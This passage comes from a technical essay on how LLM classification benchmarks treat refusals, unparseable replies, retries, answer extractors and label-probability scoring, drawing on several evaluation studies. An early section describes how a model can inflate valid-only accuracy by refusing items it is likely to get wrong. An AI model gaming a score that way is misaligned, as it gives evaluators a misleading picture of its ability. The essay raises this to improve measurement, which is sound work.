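Defaulting to hateful gives the highest recall, precision and accuracy in the table, but only because every refusal in this test was for a hateful post. If the 40 refusals had been spread over the two classes in proportion to their size, 36 would have been for neutral posts, and the same default would have labelled all 36 as hateful.

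An evaluator who chooses the default label after seeing the correct labels of the refused posts is fitting the scoring rule to the test data. Someone building a moderation tool can legitimately use a pattern in the refusals, but should establish it on one set of labelled posts and measure the result on another.

### Why exclusion rewards refusing hard cases

Suppose the 40 refused posts are the hardest to classify, because they use irony or coded language. A second model also gets 54 of the other 60 hateful posts right, but it attempts the 40 hard ones too and gets 20 of them right, so its recall is 74 out of 100.

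If the evaluator excludes refusals, the first model has a recall of 90% and appears to be 16 points better, although it found 20 fewer hateful posts. If the evaluator counts refusals as wrong, the second model leads by 74% to 54%.

A model can raise its expected valid-only accuracy without classifying anything better, by refusing any item on which its chance of being right is below its average on the items it answers. For example, a model that classifies one easy post correctly and refuses the other 999 has a valid-only accuracy of 100%.

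Some refusals are useful. If a model refuses the posts it is likely to misclassify, a person could label them instead. Counting every refusal as an error would hide this ability, and valid-only accuracy doesn't measure it properly unless the reader also knows how many posts the model refused.

### Asking again gives some models extra attempts

Retrying returns every post to the calculation. This avoids the main fault of exclusion, but it gives more attempts to models that fail more often.

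Suppose a model's sampled replies to a borderline post contain the correct label 40% of the time, the wrong label 20% of the time and no label the other 40%. With one attempt, the model has a 40% chance of being scored as correct. If the evaluator keeps asking until it gets a label, the chance rises to 40/(40 + 20), or 67%. A second model that always gives a label and is right 40% of the time stays at 40%, because the evaluator accepts its first reply, right or wrong.

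Both models were equally likely to be right on the first attempt. The retry rule gave one of them a new draw whenever its reply had no readable label, and it took an average of 1.67 requests to get one. The 67% correctly describes how often that model is right when it gives a label, but the other model had no retries. A fairer comparison might give both models the same number of requests and score each on its majority vote.

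Whether a retry helps also depends on the decoding settings. With greedy decoding, the same prompt will normally produce the same refusal, so the evaluator has to raise the temperature or reword the request. The final score then mixes labels obtained under different conditions.

Most programs also need a limit on the number of attempts. If each reply to a post has a 60% chance of containing a label, 6.4% of such posts will still have no label after three attempts, and the evaluator must handle these using one of the other conventions. A paper that uses retries should therefore report the limit, any change of settings, how it handled the remaining failures, and the coverage on the first attempt.

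### Should a format failure count against the model?

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* defends counting unreadable replies as errors, arguing that they partly reflect a model's ability to follow instructions in the language being tested. In its main example, Gemma-3-4B received the same boxing instruction in Korean and English, but the parser failed on 97.99% of its Korean replies and only 13.33% of its English ones. The paper concludes that the difference comes at least partly from the model's command of Korean.

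The opposing argument is that a test of knowledge should not mark answers wrong for their format. A reply that names the right option but leaves out the box still shows knowledge of the answer, and marking it wrong makes the score a mix of knowledge and the ability to follow a format.

The paper's own figures give this argument some support. The Korean failure rate of 97.99% is exactly the share of replies without a box. When the researchers improved their Korean parser and rescored the replies, the failure rate fell to 1.14%. In another table in the same appendix, 43.4% of the replies are listed as having neither a box nor an answer that the rules could find, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. By either figure, though, more than half of the supposed failures contained an answer that a better parser could read. Gemma-3-4B did have trouble following the instruction in Korean, but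 that doesn't show it was unable to answer the questions.

For each model, the researchers read ten of the failures that remained after the update, 160 in all, and found a valid answer in only two. The others contained irrelevant explanations, repeated answer choices or no answer at all. Those replies would earn no credit even if format didn't matter, so the disagreement is about replies that contain an answer in the wrong form.

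How to treat those replies depends on what the score should measure. If it should measure how much a model knows about Korean history, a missing box doesn't matter. The evaluator should improve the parser until a manual check finds almost no answers among the unparsed replies, then count the remaining ones as wrong or report the bounds. Excluding them would again reward a model for avoiding hard questions.

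If the evaluation is meant to test whether the model follows instructions, the box is part of the task and omitting it is an error. But a single strict score is a poor way to report the result, because it combines format errors with classification errors. A strict accuracy of 60% could come from a model that always follows the format and gets 60% of the answers right, or from one that follows it two-thirds of the time and gets 90% of those answers right. A different prompt may be enough to raise the second model's score, but the first has to classify more accurately. Jiang and colleagues avoid this ambiguity in *TIPS* by publishing the share of valid replies next to the score.

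The choice had little effect on BenchHub's overall ranking. The rankings before and after rescoring had a correlation of 0.99, and *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* attributes the small differences mainly to Gemma-3-4B's corrected position. This is reassuring for the paper's general conclusions about the models, but less so for anyone deciding whether to use Gemma-3-4B in Korean, because the correlation across 15 models can be high even when one model's score is badly wrong.

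In a deployed system, a correct answer in Polish is no use if the software that receives it can't read Polish labels. The relevant test therefore uses the same parser, retry limit and default as the finished product, and counts the cost of extra requests. In the invented example, if a moderation service sends human reviewers every post the model refuses to label as well as those it flags, they read 139 posts, including 94 of the 100 hateful ones.

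## How far have parsers moved published scores?

A few studies have measured how much the choice of parser changes scores. The cleanest design parses the same replies in two ways, so the model, the prompt and the decoding settings can't explain any difference. On multiple-choice tests, the measured effect ranges from almost nothing to 79 percentage points. It depends on how well the parser suits the way a model usually writes its answers, so the same parser can barely affect some models' scores and sharply lower others.

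### Thirty-six models, each read twice

*BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard et al., 2026) tested 36 open-weight models (135 million to 70 billion parameters) zero-shot on 15 benchmarks, six of them multiple-choice. The researchers used greedy decoding, allowed up to 2,048 tokens per reply, and told the models to finish with "Final answer:" and the letter of the correct choice.

They then scored every reply in two ways. First, a regular expression, which is a search pattern, captured the text after "Final answer:". For multiple-choice questions, the code accepted this text only if it exactly matched the correct letter. Second, the language model Nemotron-Super-v1.5 judged whether the reply was right, given the question and the correct answer.

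The table shows how the pattern's accuracy differed from the judge's on the multiple-choice benchmarks for eight of the models. The two middle columns split the difference by cause. Small mismatches come from rounding.

| Model | Difference in accuracy (points) | No answer found | Answer found but not matched | Average change in rank among 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | −3.2 | −0.5 | −2.7 | up 3.5 |
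| Qwen-3 8B | −7.0 | −0.6 | −6.3 | up 0.7 |
| Qwen-3 14B | −19.3 | −0.7 | −18.6 | down 13.2 |
| Qwen-3 32B | −23.8 | −0.5 | −23.3 | down 17.6 |
| Llama-3 3B | −13.1 | −8.5 | −4.6 | down 0.5 |
| Llama-3 8B | −23.3 | −0.9 | −22.3 | down 6.4 |
| Llama-3 70B | −1.1 | −1.1 | −0.1 | up 1.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.2 | up 4.7 |

The pattern understated Qwen-3 32B's score by 23.8 points and lowered its rank by about 18 places. Gemma-3 27B's accuracy barely changed, but the model rose almost five places because the pattern lowered other models' scores below its own. A model's rank can therefore be wrong even when the parser reads all of that model's replies correctly.

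From 4B upwards, the loss in the Qwen-3 family grows with the size of the model. The pattern took 20.6 points more from the 32B model than from the 4B model, so the larger one would have to be more than 20.6 points better just to come out ahead. Someone who saw only the pattern's scores might conclude that extra size had bought little or nothing. (The smallest Qwen-3 model, at 0.6B, breaks the trend with a loss of 20.8 points.)

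Losses also varied widely between benchmarks. Qwen-3 32B lost 5.8 points on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and 38.6 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The largest loss for any model was on ARC-Easy, a test of school science, where SmolLM 1.7B scored 79.2 points lower with the pattern than with the judge. A model that got at least 79% of the questions right therefore received a score of 21% or less.

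Almost all of Qwen-3 32B's misread replies were right answers marked wrong. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the two parsing methods disagreed on 28.3% of its replies, and the accuracy measured with the pattern was 27.9 points lower. For both figures to hold, the pattern must have wrongly marked about 28.1% of the replies as incorrect and only about 0.2% as correct. Testing more questions would not have fixed this, because errors that almost all lower the score don't average out.

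### Finding an answer and matching it

This kind of parser can fail to find an answer in the reply, which is a parse failure, or it can find the correct answer and then fail to match it to the correct option. Qwen-3 32B lost half a point to the first error and 23.3 points to the second. The parse failure rate on MMLU was only 0.1%, so an evaluator who checked nothing else would have assumed that the parser worked.

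Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues give an example of a failed match from mathematics, but none from multiple choice. The correct answer was 45, and the model ended with "Final answer:" followed by 45 inside a typesetting command that draws a box around it. The pattern captured the command along with the number, so the comparison with the correct answer failed. A multiple-choice reply ending "Final answer: B) Africa" could fail the same way, because the pattern they print captures the rest of the line and "B) Africa" is not identical to "B".

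Another of their experiments confirms that matching was the main problem. They trained a small model to judge replies and first used it only when the pattern found nothing. On multiple-choice questions, this raised agreement with the large judge from 88.8% to 90.5%. Agreement rose to 97.7% when the small model judged every reply, because it could then also correct replies that the pattern had read and wrongly rejected.

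Parse failures also lower accuracy less than their frequency suggests, because a failure changes the score only if the reply contained the right answer. On GPQA, the pattern found no answer in 36.4% of the replies from Llama-3 1B, but the model lost only 3.8 points because the judge also marked most of those replies wrong. OLMo-3 32B had a failure rate of 51.1% on the same benchmark and lost 22.3 points.

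A model that follows the format on one kind of task may ignore it on another. Llama-3 70B lost 1.1 points on multiple choice but 30.4 on open-ended mathematics, nearly all of them because the pattern found no final answer. Mathematics is not classification, but the difference shows that a parser's success on one benchmark is little evidence that it will work on another.

Eleven people labelled 3,212 of the replies, and their labels matched the judge's 97.5% of the time. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, agreement was between 96.3% and 97.5%. About a third of the 80 disagreements concerned replies that a reader could reasonably mark either way. Another 19% were mistakes by the human and 17% were mistakes by the judge. Errors at this rate can't produce a gap of 24 points, but they could easily produce the 0.1-point gap for Gemma-3 27B, so that result means only that any effect was too small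 to detect.

The 97.5% is how often people agreed with the judge. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues scored the search pattern against the judge's labels rather than the human ones, although they describe a poor correlation with human judgement in their abstract. Unlike the "label-blind" parser in *TIPS*, the judge was also given the correct answer, and may therefore have marked some ambiguous replies as correct.

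The 23.8-point loss also comes from one strict pattern combined with one strict comparison. If the rejected replies mostly looked like "B) Africa", a slightly looser rule that took only the letter after the marker would recover most of the loss with no drawback. The study doesn't test such a rule, so it shows how much a plausible parser can lower a score, but not that search patterns in general must lower it that much.

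### A new parser on AG News

On AG News, Dwivedi and Soni's second parser removed all of Llama 3.3 70B's zero-shot parse failures and raised its macro-F1 from 0.796 to 0.907. This moved the model from fourth to first among the five they tested.

Their explanation is that the model wrote long sentences in which the first parser couldn't find the label. Their example is the sentence ending in "World" mentioned earlier. It comes from a run with five worked examples in the prompt, but they present it as typical of the failures.

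This explanation doesn't fit the printed code, which would have found "World". The reply also seems too long for the stated limit of 20 tokens. Nineteen words and several punctuation marks come before "World", and each takes at least one token, so the limit would have cut the reply off before the label and the second parser could not have found it either.

The published failure rates allow a stricter test. Both printed parsers look for "World", "Sports", "Business" and "Science/Technology". The second is more flexible only in what it allows between "Science" and "Technology", so it can match a reply that the first missed only if the reply says something like "Science Technology".

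At zero-shot, the second parser labelled 39 replies that the first could not parse. The printed code could just have produced this result, since the sample contains 51 Science/Technology articles. With five examples in the prompt, the first parser failed on 152 of the 200 replies and the second on four. If the printed code had produced these figures, the second parser would have assigned at least 148 articles to Science/Technology, leaving at most 52 replies for the 149 articles in the other three classes. Macro-F1 could then have been at most about 0.50. Dwivedi and Soni report 0.785, so the parsers they ran must have differed from the ones they printed.

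The macro-F1 they report, 0.796, is also inconsistent with the scoring rule they describe, which counts every parse failure against every class. Under that rule, the 39 failures would give each class at least 39 false positives and 39 false negatives. Macro-F1 could then be no more than about 0.51, even if the model had classified the other 161 articles perfectly. The reported score fits the usual rule, which counts a failure only as a false negative for the article's own class.

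The first program may have accepted only replies identical to a label, which would explain most of this. It would then have rejected "World." with a full stop or "World" in bold, although those replies fit within 20 tokens and the second parser would read them correctly. The paper says that the punctuation around the label prevented an "exact-match resolution", which describes a stricter program than the printed one. Only the stored replies and the code that read them could confirm or rule out this explanation.

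The rise is believable. Under the usual scoring rule, it would mean that about 37 of the 39 recovered labels were correct, roughly in line with the model's accuracy on the other articles. If both programs read the same stored replies, the figures support only the claim that some change in how the evaluators read this model's answers raised macro-F1 by about 0.11. They don't show which change it was, so another evaluator can't use them to decide what to fix.

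First place is less certain because, with only 200 articles, the top two models' 95% confidence intervals overlap. The interval is 0.864 to 0.945 for Llama 3.3 70B's new score and 0.842 to 0.925 for Gemini Flash Lite, in second place.

A second score in the same study may also reflect a measurement artefact. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.525 zero-shot and 0.865 with one worked example. Dwivedi and Soni think the model could classify the articles but needed an example to learn the format. They don't report its parse failure rate, so readers can't tell how much of the low zero-shot score comes from wrong labels and how much from missing ones.

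### How often do parsers agree with people?

Comparing two parsers shows that they differ, but not which is right. For *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) therefore had people read the replies. They ran eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on MMLU-Redux, a corrected selection of 5,700 MMLU questions, using greedy decoding and a 512-token limit. Four annotators then read 1,000 of the replies and recorded which option each reply gave, or that it gave no valid answer. All four read the same 200, and each read another 200 alone.

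The researchers used four kinds of prompt. One left the format open, one asked for reasoning first, one required an ending such as "Answer: C", and one contained five worked examples. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two readers would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The table gives kappa times 100, so 0 means agreement no better than chance and 100 means perfect agreement. The search method tries 18 patterns in order until one matches, and the researchers had tuned these patterns on a sample of the replies. xFinder, described below, is a family of language models trained to read answers. The probability method takes the letter to which the model assigns the highest probability of coming first, regardless of the written reply.

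| Reader | Open format | Reasoning first | Required format | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 search patterns | 90.7 | 84.3 | 97.9 | 97.3 |
| xFinder, 8B | 95.8 | 89.7 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| xFinder, 0.5B | 94.8 | 90.3 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| Letter probabilities | 74.7 | – | 94.1 | 90.4 |
| One person with another | 98.2 | 97.0 | 98.7 | 100.0 |

The search patterns parsed the replies almost as reliably as people did when the prompt required a format. When the prompt asked for reasoning first, the patterns' kappa fell by 13.6 points, while agreement between people fell by only 1.7. People could still understand most of the longer replies, so the drop came mainly from the patterns.

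Kappa can be roughly converted to a disagreement rate. If the four letters are about equally common, two readers agree by chance a quarter of the time, so a kappa of 84.3 means that the patterns and the people disagreed on about 12 replies in 100, and a kappa of 97.9 means they disagreed on fewer than 2. Twelve misread replies in 100 would be enough to reorder most leaderboards if they fell mainly on a few models.

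With roughly 250 replies per type of prompt, differences of about a point, such as the one between the two xFinder models, mean little, but the gap between prompts is far too large to dismiss. The models are small and at least a generation old, so current models may have different error rates.

Rules of this kind also fail in predictable ways, and even this parser, which its programmers had tuned with some care, has the first-label problem. One of its 18 patterns accepts a capital letter followed by a full stop at the start of the reply. A reply that begins by repeating the options, starting with "A.", would match that pattern, and the code would record A unless an earlier pattern had already matched something like "Answer: C".

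The required format made replies easier to parse. When replies had a required ending, 18 search patterns came within half a point of an 8-billion-parameter model at parsing them. The format can also change how well a model answers, which a later section covers.

### Models that read other models' replies

Language models can replace search patterns in two ways. An extractor reads a reply and returns the option it contains, which the evaluator's code compares with the correct answer. A judge, like Nemotron in the first study, is given the correct answer and returns only "right" or "wrong". An extractor fits classification better, because calculating precision and recall for each class requires knowing which wrong labels the model gave, which a judge doesn't report.

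Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) made the early case for extractors in *xFinder*. They collected replies from ten models, recorded the answer in each reply, and trained 19 models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters to find it. They tested these extractors on 4,482 replies to tasks not used in training. The correct readings came from two rounds of human annotation. The comparison included the search patterns of three widely used evaluation programs, one of which is the LM Eval Harness, the software behind Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. The figures are the percentages of replies that each method parsed correctly.

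| Reader | Option letters | Category labels | All types |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCompass patterns | 77.5 | – | 74.4 |
| LM Eval Harness patterns | 65.9 | 83.8 | 67.8 |
| UltraEval patterns | 59.5 | – | 39.8 |
| GPT-4 | 65.8 | 67.1 | 69.6 |
| xFinder, 0.5B | 94.8 | 92.8 | 93.4 |
| xFinder, 8B | 95.5 | 95.4 | 95.2 |

The column for category labels covers tasks like AG News, where the model answers with the label itself. The harness patterns still misread about one reply in six on these tasks, but they did better than on single letters, probably because a word like "Sports" is harder to confuse with ordinary text than a lone "A".

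The tests behind these results somewhat favoured xFinder. The same team defined a correct reading, trained its models on that definition and tested every reader against it. The test replies also came from prompts that set no format, and the patterns of the time were not written for such replies. When Molfese and colleagues compared xFinder with patterns tuned to the models being tested, using open-format replies, its lead shrank to about five points of kappa. A large part of the original gap therefore came from patterns that fitted the replies badly.

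Scores can also differ widely between two sets of answer-reading rules. Yu and colleagues copied only these rules from the harness, OpenCompass and UltraEval, and kept the other settings the same. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama-3 8B scored 80.3% with the harness rules, 77.0% with OpenCompass's and 2.2% with UltraEval's. The rules for reading numbers don't carry over to classification, but the example shows the effect of parsing alone. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, one small model ranked first of ten under UltraEval's rules and fifth under OpenCompass's.

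Yu and colleagues treat the similar rankings from their two xFinder models as a sign of reliability. This is weak evidence, much weaker than the human readings, because both models learned from the same examples and may share the same mistakes.

A general-purpose model can be an unreliable judge of replies. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues compared the verdicts of several such models with Nemotron's. On MMLU, Qwen-3 14B agreed with Nemotron 98.6% of the time, but Qwen-3 0.6B agreed only 50.2% of the time, no better than chance and far below the search pattern's 88.1%. After training on about a million judged replies, the same 0.6B model reached 94.3%. Their own judge, which has only 210 million parameters, reached 98.5%. However, it was trained on Nemotron's verdicts, so that figure partly measures how well it reproduces them, including any mistakes.

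Simple rules sometimes match replies to answer options better than trained classifiers do. Stroligo, Shamray and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Classifiers for Mapping Generative LLM Responses to Answer Options*, compared the two on three sets of LLM replies to questionnaires written for people. To their surprise, their best trained classifier did worse than a program that searched each reply for the wording of the options.

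This result doesn't really conflict with *BERT-as-a-Judge*. The pattern that did so badly for Qwen-3 32B required a fixed phrase and then an exact match, while Stroligo and colleagues used a looser rule that matched the text of the options themselves. Their classifiers also had to choose among options without being told the correct one, which is harder than deciding whether a reply agrees with a given answer. Together, the studies give no reason to prefer a trained reader by default, and they suggest testing a good set of rules first.

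### When the reader supplies the answer

Extractors can return an answer that the reply never gave, an error that search patterns rarely make. Molfese and colleagues examined the cases where xFinder and the annotators disagreed. Most often, xFinder had returned an option where the annotators had found no valid answer.

Some of these replies contradicted themselves. In one, the reasoning that most Venus figurines come from Europe (option A) was followed by "Answer: B. Africa". Others listed several options as correct, one after another. The researchers built 1,000 test replies of each kind. The 8B xFinder model marked 1.9% of the contradictory replies and 10.9% of the multiple-answer replies as invalid, and the 0.5B model marked less than 1% of either kind.

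The first figure partly reflects a disagreement about which answer should count. Yu and colleagues define the answer as the one given after the reasoning, so for xFinder the Venus reply answers B. An examiner who marks only the final line would agree, but an annotator who wants to know what the model "meant" would not. The second figure is harder to excuse, because the same definition says that a reply with several competing answers and no conclusion has no valid answer.

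A further test shows that some of the extra answers come from the extractor answering the question itself. Molfese and colleagues wrote three ambiguous replies that committed to no option and attached them to real questions, so the correct reading was always "no valid answer". For one of these replies, on MMLU-Redux, the 8B xFinder model returned an option in 58.9% of cases, and 68.2% of those options were the correct answer to the question. Guessing among four choices would be correct about 25% of the time.

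Suppose a tested model gives no real answer to 10 of 100 questions, and the extractor behaves as it did in that test. The extractor would return an option for about six of them and get four right. The tested model's accuracy would rise by four points because of answers the extractor supplied. A more capable extractor would inflate the score further because it would solve more of the questions. The 0.5B xFinder model returned an option even more often for another of the ambiguous replies, in 96.9% of cases, but only 23.1% of these were correct. That is close to what the random-label convention described earlier would produce.

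Evaluators who use an extractor often check it on a sample, but the check needs care. *LogicSkills* (Rabern, Mondorf and Plank, 2026) tested models on formal logic. In one task, which is close to classification, the model reads some premises and picks which of six statements must follow from them. GPT-4o extracted the answers. The researchers sampled 100 replies from all their tasks, checked whether each extracted answer was faithful to the reply, and put the extractor's accuracy at 98–99%.

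GPT-4o also did the first round of the audit. It flagged five extractions as doubtful, and a person then checked those five and ten of the remaining 95. The person confirmed one clear error, where a model had changed its answer partway through and the extractor kept the old one. Three of the other flagged replies contradicted themselves, so no reading was clearly right. If GPT-4o misread a reply the same way during extraction and the audit, only the ten spot checks could reveal it. All ten were clean, but that is compatible with an error rate of up to about one in four among the unflagged replies. The extractor may well be as good as reported, but a person would have to read more of the 95 to establish that.

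The same study shows why it helps to let an extractor return no answer. Rabern and colleagues trained a small Llama model on two other logic tasks, and its accuracy at picking valid statements fell from 36.7% to 21.3%. Their extractor returned "indeterminate" when a reply never settled on an answer, which showed that the share of replies with an answer had fallen from 97.3% to 61.0%. Accuracy on those replies had hardly changed, at 37.7% before training and 35.0% after. The overall score fell mostly because the trained model more often wrote derivations that never reached a choice. An extractor that always returned an option would have hidden this and made the model look worse at logic.

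One precaution is to withhold the question from the model that reads the reply. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained a version of their judge that saw only the reply and the correct answer, and its agreement with Nemotron on multiple choice fell only from 97.7% to 97.3%. The protection would be weaker for an extractor because it also needs the list of options, and Molfese and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models did well on multiple-choice tests from the options alone.

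## Does reading label probabilities give the same score as reading the text?

Label scoring doesn't need a parser. A program computes how probable each label on the list is as the model's answer and picks the most probable one, so every item gets a valid label and coverage is always 100%. Accuracy is almost identical to that of written answers if the prompt is suitable, but otherwise the two methods can differ by more than 40 points for the same model on the same questions.

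### Three ways to score a label

The simplest method suits multiple-choice questions. The prompt lists the options under letters and stops where the answer should begin. The program then compares the probabilities of the letters alone as the next token:

ŷ = the letter c in {A, B, C, D} with the highest P(c | π(x))

If B has a probability of 0.30 and the other letters have less, the program records B, even if the most probable token is "The" at 0.50.

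A label of several tokens needs a score for the whole sequence. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed after the tokens before it. Programs usually add logarithms instead of multiplying:

total(y) = log P(t₁ | π(x)) + log P(t₂ | π(x), t₁) + … + log P(tₙ | π(x), t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one, so this total tends to favour short labels. Length normalization divides it by the number of tokens:

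normalized(y) = total(y) / n

The two formulas can pick different labels. In this invented example, the label list for news articles includes "Public Health", "Public Transport" and "Business & Personal Finance":

| Label | Token probabilities | Product | Total | Total / n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Health | 0.30, 0.50 | 0.150 | −1.90 | −0.95 |
| Business & Personal Finance | 0.10, 0.90, 0.95, 0.98 | 0.084 | −2.48 | −0.62 |

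Public Health has the higher total log-probability, but the business label has the higher average per token. "Public" is three times as probable as "Business", but once "Business" is in place, the label's last three tokens are almost certain, which raises its average. A milder length penalty, which Google researchers devised for machine translation, divides the total by ((5 + n)/6)^0.6, where n is the number of tokens. With this penalty, Public Health still scores higher, at −1.73 against −1.94.

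Both biases occur in practice. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2025) used Llama 3.1 8B to score ten topic labels without worked examples. The model picked short labels such as "Health" and "Sports" far too often when labels were ranked by their total scores. Normalization spread the predictions better, but the model then picked "Business & Finance" too often.

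Label-scoring methods also differ in whether the prompt lists the answer options. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) distinguishes lettered scoring, where the prompt lists all the options, from cloze scoring, where the program appends each option to the question separately. *HEAD-QA v2* (2025), a benchmark of healthcare exam questions, scored each option separately and got notably lower accuracy than by prompting for an answer. The paper suggests that a model can't work by elimination when it is given the options one at a time.

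### The tree of label tokens

The labels on a list often share tokens, so a program can arrange them as a tree. For the film-review dataset SST-5, with one token per word, it looks like this:

```
start ── negative
      ── neutral
      ── positive
      ── very ── negative
              ── positive
```

A token helps choose between labels only where the tree of label tokens branches. In "very positive", the first token separates the two strong labels from the other three, and the second separates "very positive" from "very negative".

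In the fact-checking dataset FEVER, the tree branches only at the first token. After the first token of NOT ENOUGH INFO, no other label is possible, so the remaining tokens give no information about the claim. Cook and Song tested rules that add up only the scores of tokens at branching points. On Banking77, a set of 77 kinds of customer request, this removed 96% of the model's computing steps and hardly changed the accuracy. Public Health would also win in the invented example under these rules, because "Business" is the only token in the longer label that has an alternative.

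Label scoring can disagree with greedy decoding even when every reply is a valid label, because greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each step instead of comparing the probabilities of whole labels. Suppose that "very" has a probability of 0.40 and "neutral" 0.35, and that "positive" and "negative" are equally likely after "very". Greedy decoding writes "very" and ends with either "very positive" or "very negative", each with a total probability of 0.20. Label scoring picks "neutral" at 0.35. No parser could remove this disagreement.

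Spelling variants have a similar effect. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) adds the probabilities of an answer with and without a leading space. An answer with two variants at 0.25 each would then total 0.50 and rank above another answer at 0.40, although greedy decoding would output the other answer.

### When the model is about to write something else

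First-token scoring assumes that the reply will begin with an option letter. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested this on six chat models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families. They used a trained classifier to identify the option the model chose in its written reply, then compared it with the highest-scoring letter. On 414 survey questions about public issues, the two disagreed in up to 66.2% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 model. The rate fell to 13.3% for the largest.

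Some replies opened with a phrase such as "Sure", so only the remaining first-token probability was split among the answer letters. Other replies were refusals. The smallest Llama 2 model refused about half of the survey questions and every question in the "moral scenarios" part of MMLU, the test of academic knowledge. Its text scored zero on that part, but first-token scoring still credited it with answers.

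The gap in accuracy between the two methods understates how often their answers differ. On MMLU as a whole, the same model's first-token letter differed from the answer in its text on 51.4% of questions, but its accuracy was 34.9% by first token and 41.0% by text. For one Mistral model, the answers differed on 15.1% of questions, but the accuracies differed by less than one percentage point.

*Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers were also more stable than first-token answers when the researchers altered the questions. The two were about equally stable for the one model whose first-token and written answers agreed.

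The mismatch also occurs in newer models. In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) checked how often the most probable first token was a valid option. On MMLU, this was the case for 85.9% of questions with Qwen2 7B, but only 10.7% with Phi-4 and 9.5% with Llama 3.1 8B.

The score from label probabilities can be high even when a model's most probable token is rarely an option letter. On SciQ, a science test, Llama's most probable token was an option letter for only 2.4% of questions, yet the highest-scoring letter was correct 97.1% of the time. Gemma 2 9B scored 31.8% on the same test, but 98.3% when the researchers began its reply with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:". The same opening raised its MMLU score from 33.9% to 72.1%. The original SciQ score evidently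 understated how many of the questions Gemma could answer, and an evaluator could not have detected this from the score alone.

Prefilling, which means writing the start of the model's reply for it, raised the average score of each of the eight models tested by between 1.8 and 25.9 points. However, it lowered Gemma 7B's score on a test of moral choices by 13 points. Instructing the model in the prompt to answer only with an option was less reliable, and lowered Mistral Nemo's MMLU score by seven points.

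Programs often rescale the labels' probabilities to sum to one, which hides how little probability the labels received in total. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a task that isolates the mechanism, though it involves forecasting rather than classification. The prompt quotes a multiple-choice question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D, and then asks how many of 100 readers would get it right, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the permitted answers. In one example, Qwen3 4B gave the letter A a probability of almost 1 and the five permitted numbers a combined probability of about five trillionths, but the program still returned a forecast. Across three Qwen3 models, such forecasts predicted a reader's success no better than chance.

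Guo and colleagues propose a check that needs no reference labels. It sums the probabilities of the labels' distinct first tokens before any rescaling. If this sum, called the option mass, is below 0.5 on a typical item, the model will write something other than a label more often than not.

Low option mass is a warning, but it doesn't prove that the score is bad. In another of their tests, the words "True" and "False" together had less than a ten-millionth of the probability, yet their rescaled values separated right answers from wrong ones well. High option mass doesn't rule out a fault either. If every option begins with the same token, such as a space, the mass can be close to 1 even though the options all get the same score. According to Guo and colleagues, *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that accuracy changed by up to 11% depending on whether the program treated the space and the letter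 as one token.

The two methods can still give very different scores for recent models, and either score can be the higher one. On the cybersecurity test RedSage-Bench, Berriche and colleagues measured 86.6% for Gemma 4 by probability and 45.7% by text. Qwen3.6 scored 59.2% by probability and 85.9% by text, so the models' ranking reversed. A program that reads the first token probably does so before Qwen3.6 has done any reasoning. If so, the model's two scores differ because it did different amounts of work on the question, not because one method misread its answer.

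*Inference for Reasoning Models* found a gap between the two scores of 56 points for a Qwen model, 12.6 for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.6 for Mistral 7B. The Qwen gap came from a prompt template that didn't fit the position where the program read the probabilities. Three settings that did fit still differed by two points. The study didn't establish why the models differed so much.

### Eleven models on five datasets

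Cook and Song provide the most direct comparison for text classification. They ran eleven open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on five datasets: FEVER (3 labels), SST-5 (5 labels), 20 Newsgroups (discussion-forum posts, 20 labels), Banking77 (77 labels) and CLINC150 (requests to a virtual assistant, 151 labels). The prompts listed the permitted labels and asked only for a label, and the models didn't reason before answering. Decoding was greedy except in one method, which sampled ten replies at temperature 0.5 and took the most common label.

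They also measured how well each method's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and the share of answers that are right, so lower is better. The table gives means over nine models and five datasets, excluding the two small Llama 3.2 models.

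| Method | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written label | 0.724 | 0.715 | 0.500 | 0.276 |
| Written label, ten samples | 0.724 | 0.715 | 0.569 | 0.254 |
| Written label, then "True" or "False" | 0.724 | 0.715 | 0.741 | 0.227 |
| JSON reply, then confidence as a percentage | 0.722 | 0.719 | 0.658 | 0.212 |
| JSON reply, then confidence in words | 0.723 | 0.720 | 0.636 | 0.150 |
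| Label scoring, total | 0.723 | 0.715 | 0.764 | 0.223 |
| Label scoring, normalized | 0.723 | 0.715 | 0.759 | 0.213 |
| Label scoring, normalized at branching points | 0.723 | 0.715 | 0.754 | 0.185 |
| Written single-token code | 0.671 | 0.663 | 0.500 | 0.329 |
| Label scoring, single-token code | 0.667 | 0.662 | 0.758 | 0.256 |

(In the third row, the model judges its own answer, and the confidence is the probability of "True". Where a method gave no confidence, Cook and Song assumed 100%, which produces an AUROC of 0.5.)

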